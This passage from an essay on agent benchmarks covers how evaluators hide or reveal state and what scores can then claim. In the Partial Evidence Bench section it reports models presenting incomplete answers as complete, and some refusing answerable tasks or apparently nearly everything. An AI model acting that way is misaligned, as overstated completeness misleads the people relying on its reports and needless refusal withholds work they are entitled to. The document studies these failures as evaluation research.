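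The size of the improvement is uncertain. In a separate batch of 25 rounds with the same calculated probabilities, GPT-4o chose the safe door only 84% of the time. In a larger simulation of breaking into a computer network, with 64 possible states, supplying the belief made no clear difference to the score.

Kumar and colleagues supplied beliefs in three benchmarks, ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and BabyAI, by letting agents ask at any time where an object might be, without using a step. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was looking for an egg, the first answer gave seven places a probability of 0.14 each. Five searches later, only the garbage can and the sink were left, at 0.50 each. The egg was in the garbage can, and the agent finished in 20 of its 30 steps.

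Another experiment tested whether the probabilities themselves helped, using the version of ALFWorld in which some locations were much more likely than others. Some agents received the possible locations with probabilities, and others received only the locations, in random order. Both groups had similar success rates by the end of the budget, but the agents with probabilities completed more of their tasks early. With a smaller budget, they would have succeeded more often than the other group.

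Sonnet gained little from the belief in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, where it was already close to the maximum score. In BabyAI, where it had more room to improve, the belief substantially raised its success and speed. Kumar and colleagues conclude that beliefs help when a task is hard for the model.

However, the BabyAI result doesn't show that Sonnet was bad at inference, because the belief also gave it other kinds of help. It came with a map of everything the agent had seen, which helps with memory. It also used two facts that weren't in the ordinary prompt: every room is six squares by six, and the target never starts within two squares of the agent. The researchers tested a version with memory alone, but not with Sonnet or in BabyAI. To isolate inference, an evaluator would have to calculate the belief using only the agent's observations and the rules in its prompt, then compare how the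 agent does with that belief and with a plain record of the same observations.

### Whether the agent uses what it receives

An agent may do equally well with and without some information because it never uses that information. Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026) test for this directly in *Do Embodied VLMs Actually Use Their Scene-Graph Memory?* Their agent walks through two to seven rooms of a simulated house and then answers multiple-choice questions, such as whether it saw a sink before a houseplant. It gets no images while answering, so it has to rely on a scene graph, a record of the rooms, the objects in them and when each object came into view.

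A memory might not help because the facts are missing from it, because they don't reach the model in a usable form, or because the model receives them and answers without using them. One experiment tested the last possibility by giving the model the scene graph from a different walk and counting how many answers changed. Some answers change by chance, so the same test was also run twice with nothing altered, and 9 to 12 of the 800 answers changed.

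| Memory supplied | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 64.8% |
| Scene graph written out as text | 75.9% |
| Scene graph as numerical input, one item per room or object | 67.1% |
| Both | 76.9% |
| Text made from the simulator's own records | 83.4% |

The text version raised scores by 30 points on questions about the route, such as the order in which objects appeared. It made almost no difference on questions about what was in each room. The model answered 70.5% of those correctly with no memory, because it had learned in training which answers were likely. A high score on these questions is therefore weak evidence that the model remembers anything.

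When the model had only the numerical version of the graph, swapping in the wrong graph changed 83 answers and lowered accuracy on route questions by 6.5 points, so the model was using it to some extent. When the model had both the numerical and text versions, swapping the numerical one changed 12 answers, no more than chance, while swapping the text changed 203 and lowered overall accuracy by 16.4 points. The model had learned to rely on the text and ignore the numerical version, which cannot be seen from its accuracy of 76.9%.

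The last row of the table is a privileged condition because it uses the simulator's records, which no robot could read. The 7.5-point gap between it and the ordinary text comes from errors in the memory, which included only about half of the object types visible in each image. This part of the shortfall is a perception problem and would remain even if a model used its memory perfectly. Garg and colleagues tested one fairly small model on one benchmark, so other models may perform differently on the two inputs.

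The swap is easy to add to most agent benchmarks. If an evaluator reveals that the egg is in fridge 1 and the score doesn't change, they can try giving a false location. Chen and Chen's best ALFWorld agent went straight to the false location in every game, so it was clearly using the hint. An agent that ignored the false location would probably have ignored the true one too, so its unchanged score wouldn't show how well it copes without the information.

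### Reading the pattern of scores

Evaluators can extend this approach by helping the agent with one part of the task at a time. Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026) did so in *LUMINA*, using three simple games: removing items from a list, finding a node in a branching tree and crossing a grid. One kind of help was an accurate summary of the current state, which the agent could have worked out from its starting point and past moves. Another was the next small subtask on the best route to the goal. A third replaced the long record of past moves with the summary.

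For the Qwen3 models, the main ones tested, hints about the next subtask helped consistently, while the value of the other two depended on the game and the model. Agents also often chose a correct action at nearly every step and still failed long tasks. An agent that is right 98% of the time gets through 30 steps without a mistake only 55% of the time. A low success rate can therefore come from occasional slips, which a score for each step would reveal.

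Suppose an agent completes 40% of its tasks in the ordinary condition, where the full state is hidden. It completes 43% with a record of everything it has seen, 60% with a computed belief, 75% with the true state, and 95% when it also receives the next subtask. The record adds only 3 points, so memory isn't the main problem. The computed belief adds another 17, which suggests that the agent struggles with inference. The true state adds 15 more, and a fair reference would show how much of that gain any agent would lose when the state is hidden. The agent loses the final 20 points by choosing the wrong actions even with full information.

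The measured gain from each kind of help can depend on the order in which the evaluator adds them, because an agent that chooses actions badly may gain little from a more accurate belief about the state. When the state is still hidden, the hint about the next subtask has to come from a reference that can't see the state either. Otherwise, a hint such as "open cabinet 4" would reveal the egg's location.

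The table lists the patterns to look for. Several can occur together.

| Pattern of scores | Likely cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The score rises with more steps or with the true location, but a record or a computed belief adds little | Search: the agent needs more steps than it has, or doesn't look in enough places. If a fair reference loses as much, the loss is unavoidable | The ordered search of ten containers succeeds 80% of the time in 20 steps and always in 50 |
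| A record of the agent's own observations raises the score | Memory | A table of where it last saw each object raised a household agent's share of goals achieved from 48% to 61% |
| A computed belief raises the score more than a record does | Inference, or missing knowledge of the world's rules if the belief includes them | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B in ALFWorld |
| The score is higher with exact labels than with images of the same scene | Perception | PARTNR's agents completed 57% of jobs with the simulator's labels and 30% with labels from camera images |
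| The score stays low with the true state, or the agent states the facts correctly and acts against them | Action | With no stock left, Claude Sonnet 5 ordered nothing because it was counting on units stuck at a port it knew was congested |
| Replacing the information with false information changes nothing | The agent isn't using the information | The model with two versions of its scene graph ignored the numerical one |

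## Choosing what to reveal and what the score can then claim

Revealing the full state can be the right choice, depending on what a benchmark's users want to claim. If a researcher wants to know whether a model can plan, hiding an egg the task requires makes the result harder to interpret, because the agent could fail by planning badly or never finding the egg. Revealing the full state rules out a failed search as the cause.

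### The case for showing everything

Designers of planning tests have the clearest reasons to reveal the full state. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models 360 problems written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation that lists every object, every fact about the starting state, the goal and the effects of each action. Because the description is complete, a program can check each plan. Researchers can also generate new problems, which are unlikely to be in a model's training data, and make them as hard as they like; some of the block-stacking problems had hundreds of blocks.

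Conventional planning programs can read the same files, so the researchers could compare them with language models on equal terms. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems, and the best conventional planner solved 234. When the researchers replaced every name with random characters, Gemini still solved 231, so it relied little on knowing what trucks and packages usually do. Hiding locations would have spoiled this test, because the model would also have needed meaningful names to guess where things are kept.

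Robot researchers use full information for similar reasons. *OntoPlan* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) assumes a complete and correct description of a building. A language model looks up the relevant objects and states the goal, and a conventional planner works out the actions. This system completed 89% of 150 tasks in five buildings. When the language model had to write the actions itself, success fell to 31%. Both versions used the same facts about the buildings, so the drop came from the planning stage. If the facts had come from a camera, misread labels could have caused some of the failures.

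Testing with written descriptions also takes little computing time. By contrast, BEHAVIOR, a household benchmark from Stanford, simulates a robot's cameras and movements in detail. According to its *Evaluation and Rules*, loading a scene takes roughly 150 to 300 seconds on a fast graphics card, and the simulation then runs at about 14 frames per second with the official cameras. The same robot program can also get different results from the same starting point.

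BEHAVIOR's designers want robots to rely on their own sensors, but the *Benchmark Setup* also offers easier versions that can supply the robot's location, a list of objects, a complete scene graph or anything else in the simulator. The designers acknowledge that the full task is extremely complex, and they propose these versions so that researchers can concentrate on perception, planning or control. The full scene descriptions in *Embodied Agent Interface* (2024) have a similar diagnostic purpose.

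A full-state score is also a rough upper bound on how the agent would score if it had to search for information, which helps developers decide what to test next. If an agent completes only 20% of its tasks with everything visible, its developers probably have planning problems to fix before they run a test that also requires searching.

Sometimes the deployed agent will have the information that the benchmark reveals. In *SayPlan*, Rana, Haviland and colleagues (2023) used a scene graph built in advance to plan tasks for a robot in a 37-room office. They wanted to represent a large building within a language model's limited context and get plans that a robot could carry out. A robot that works in the same office every day could reasonably have such a map, just as an office agent could have access to the company's database.

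### What a planning score leaves out

Rana and colleagues tested search separately from planning, but their agent searched a map of the building rather than the building itself. When asked to find a ripe banana, GPT-4 opened the map's entry for the kitchen and then the one for the cafeteria. It found the right part of the map for 86.7% of simple requests and 73.3% of complex ones.

If someone had eaten the banana after the robot mapped the building, the map would still list it. SayPlan checks its plans in a simulator, but the simulator uses the same map, so the plan would pass and the robot would not find the banana. Rana and colleagues acknowledge that their system needs a prebuilt map and assumes that objects don't move. Their results are evidence about planning in a mapped building whose contents haven't changed.

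Nam and colleagues are equally careful, describing their results as evidence of "planning quality rather than end-to-end real-world autonomy". The 89% is misleading only if someone quotes it as a robot's success rate in an unfamiliar building.

It is hard to estimate how much lower that success rate would be. *3D Scene Graphs*, a survey by Rotondi, Argenziano and colleagues (2026), found that planning research with these maps mostly uses static scenes with everything visible. Researchers usually measure the map's accuracy and success at the task separately, often on different datasets, so they rarely learn how perception errors affect what the robot does. Multiplying the planning score by the detector's accuracy wouldn't give the answer, because one wrong label may make no difference while another makes the whole task fail.

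A planning test can also miss errors that appear only when a model has to revise its beliefs. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% on four sets of problems from PlanBench, which reveals the full state. In the coin task, the same model sometimes kept a connection after seeing that it was missing. PlanBench couldn't have exposed this mistake, because its complete and correct description leaves the model nothing to discover.

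### When a benchmark hides too much

Hiding information that the deployed agent would have makes the agent look worse than it is. Nam and colleagues included ten ambiguous requests, such as "Bring the book I was reading yesterday from the living room to my room." The robot didn't know which book or room the user meant, so their system asked, as a person would.

In one version of the test, the system got the same automatic reply to every question, which told it to make reasonable assumptions and continue. It reached the goal in one of ten tasks. When a person answered its questions, it reached the goal in eight. Ten tasks is a very small sample, but if the answers made no difference, a result this one-sided would happen by chance at most about 4% of the time.

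The automatic reply was reasonable for comparing the system with others that couldn't ask questions. But a home robot will usually have someone to ask, so the score of one in ten is weak evidence of how useful the system would be in a home.

The same problem can affect computer-use agents. Qwen3-VL-32B succeeded more than twice as often on OSWorld with a text outline as with screenshots, so a screenshot-only test would badly understate what it can do in a product that provides the outline.

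### Matching the test to the job

A good rule is to reveal what the deployed agent will have, with the same errors and delays. If a robot updates its map every night, the test should use the previous night's map, and labels that will come from a detector should include that detector's mistakes.

The example of the ten closed containers shows why the errors matter. Suppose the robot's map gives the right container 80% of the time, and otherwise the object is equally likely to be in any of the other nine. One agent checks the container the map gives and, if the object isn't there, searches the rest in order. Another checks the same container but gives up if the object isn't there. Both have 20 steps, enough for eight checks.

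| What the test supplies | Agent that keeps searching | Agent that gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect map | 100% | 100% |
| The map the robot will really have | 96% | 80% |

With the perfect map, the two agents look equally good. Removing the map altogether would also be misleading, because the agent that keeps searching would then succeed only 80% of the time.

An evaluator can create an outdated map by saving the simulator's state, moving some objects and giving the agent the saved version. The number of objects moved affects the result, so it should be based on observations of real homes.

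After a few days in a house, a home robot can have recorded the floor plan, the furniture and where it last saw most objects. A test of this robot should supply all of that, along with images from its camera and a way to ask the resident questions. The test shouldn't reveal what someone has since put in a drawer. On its first day, the robot has no map, so a claim about unfamiliar homes needs a separate test. *SayNav* describes a system that builds a scene graph as the robot explores an unfamiliar home.

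A browser assistant that can read page outlines in real use should also get them in the test, and the outlines should lack descriptions where real pages do. It shouldn't get the website's database, or identifiers that programmers added only for testing. If real pages change while the assistant is reasoning, the test pages should change too. The evaluator should also count the time needed to produce an outline, because users will have to wait for it.

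### An office agent with limited permissions

An office agent may be allowed to read only some of a company's files. A test that gives it every file would overstate how much it can find out, and would not show whether it recognises that its evidence is incomplete.

*Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) tests this with 72 tasks, divided equally between reviewing a company before a deal, auditing compliance and responding to a security incident. Each task has six invented documents, one of which contains important evidence. The agent doesn't have permission to read that document in 58 tasks but does in the other 14, so it can't do well just by always saying that something is missing.

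In one task, the agent must recommend whether a deal involving Westbridge MedTech should go ahead. The documents it can read suggest proceeding with caution, but a restricted document reveals an uninsured liability that should block the deal. The agent can't know this, but a document it can read mentions that restricted material has been left out. It should therefore withhold its recommendation and report what kind of evidence is missing, where it is and which conclusions it could change. In some other tasks, the agent may give a partial answer if it also reports the gap.

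Tallam scores the answer, the agent's judgement of whether its evidence is complete, and how well it reports what is missing. The most important score is the rate of unsafe completeness, which is the share of tasks with missing evidence in which the agent gives an answer that looks complete without correctly reporting the gap.

A simple program that answers from the visible documents and never mentions gaps necessarily has an unsafe rate of 100%. Its answers still score between 58% and 67%, depending on the kind of task, so an evaluator who looked only at the answers could miss the problem.

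Language models had mixed results on the 24 deal-review tasks:

| Model | Unsafe completeness | Answer score | Gap-report score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0% | 67.7% | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 58.6% | 53.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.8% | 46.9% | 65.0% |
| Claude Haiku | 28.6% | 48.8% | 37.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 41.7% | 35.0% |

Claude Haiku presented an incomplete answer as complete in six of the 21 tasks with missing evidence, and GPT-4o did so in one. No model did this in the audit or security tasks, though only the Claude models took the security tasks. Haiku made the opposite mistake there, refusing to answer in three of the 14 security tasks in which it could have answered.

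An agent with poor judgement can still have a low unsafe rate if it rarely answers. The simple program's scores imply that withholding an answer is correct in ten of the 24 deal-review tasks. An agent that never answered would therefore have an answer score of 41.7% and an unsafe rate of 0%, the same as Llama. Llama's score on the audit tasks also matches that of an agent that never answers, so Llama may have been refusing nearly everything.

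The benchmark has limits. Six short, tidy documents are much easier to review than a real company's files, and a model could learn the templates behind the tasks. Tallam also ran different companies' models through different software, so small differences between them aren't reliable. Tallam works for Kamiwaza AI, an enterprise AI company, and has separately proposed the kind of gap reporting that the benchmark rewards.

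The deployment rule also applies to the benchmark itself. Its documents include a warning that restricted material exists, but a real file search may omit restricted files from its results. An agent that does well with the warning might do badly without it, so the evaluator should include the warning only if the real system will provide one. If the real system won't, adding a warning to it may be easier than training the agent to suspect missing files.

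More recent evidence suggests the problem goes beyond permissions. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and Xue, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 real patient cases, and every system committed to an answer more often than the evidence justified.

### What to report

A test's label may not show what information the agent received. BEHAVIOR's 2025 competition had a standard track and a privileged track, in which teams could read facts such as object positions from the simulator. But under the 2025 *Evaluation and Rules*, even the standard track supplied segmentation, which marks out and identifies the objects in each image. The 2026 rules ban segmentation taken from the simulator, so scores from the two years aren't directly comparable.

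On BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard* for 2025, the best entry in the privileged-information track came fifth, scoring 0.095 out of 1 on the final test tasks, while the winning standard entry scored 0.260. This shows that a system with more information can still perform much worse, but not that the information was useless, because different teams built the two systems.

The 2026 rules are a good model in other ways. They base each task's time limit on how long people took, and measure how far the robot travels as well as how much of the task it completes. The organisers inspect the code that passes observations to the robot, and teams may not pick their best results from several runs. Teams may still use privileged information in training.

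The table below is a checklist for reporting any agent score, filled in for an invented ALFWorld result. In this example, the evaluator ran the same agent on the same tasks with and without giving it the locations of the objects it needed.

| What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Observation contents | The names of all searchable places at the start, and the full contents of each open place on arrival. Closed containers stay hidden until the agent opens them |
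| Action list | A list of working commands at every step, in both conditions |
| Map or memory kept by the harness | The last ten observations and actions, with no map |
| Privileged information in training | None |
| Information tested | A line giving the location of each object the task needs, with "unknown" in its place in the hidden condition |
| Tasks and attempts | 134 tasks in new rooms, with one attempt per condition |
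| Step budget | 30 |
| Score with locations revealed | 127 tasks (95%) |
| Score with locations hidden | 114 tasks (85%) |
| Results task by task | 111 solved in both conditions, 16 only with the locations, 3 only without them, 4 in neither |
| Observability gap | 9.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 3.5 to 15.9) |
| Average steps on the 111 tasks solved in both conditions | 9 with the locations, 14 without them |

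This result would justify the claim that the agent completed 85% of 134 tasks in new rooms of ALFWorld's text game within 30 steps, with all searchable places named and working commands listed.

The result would not justify the claim that the agent can complete 95% of household tasks in a home it has never seen. The agent reached 95% only when the prompt gave the objects' locations. Even in the hidden condition, it never had to discover the layout of a room, recognise an object through a camera or physically operate a microwave.
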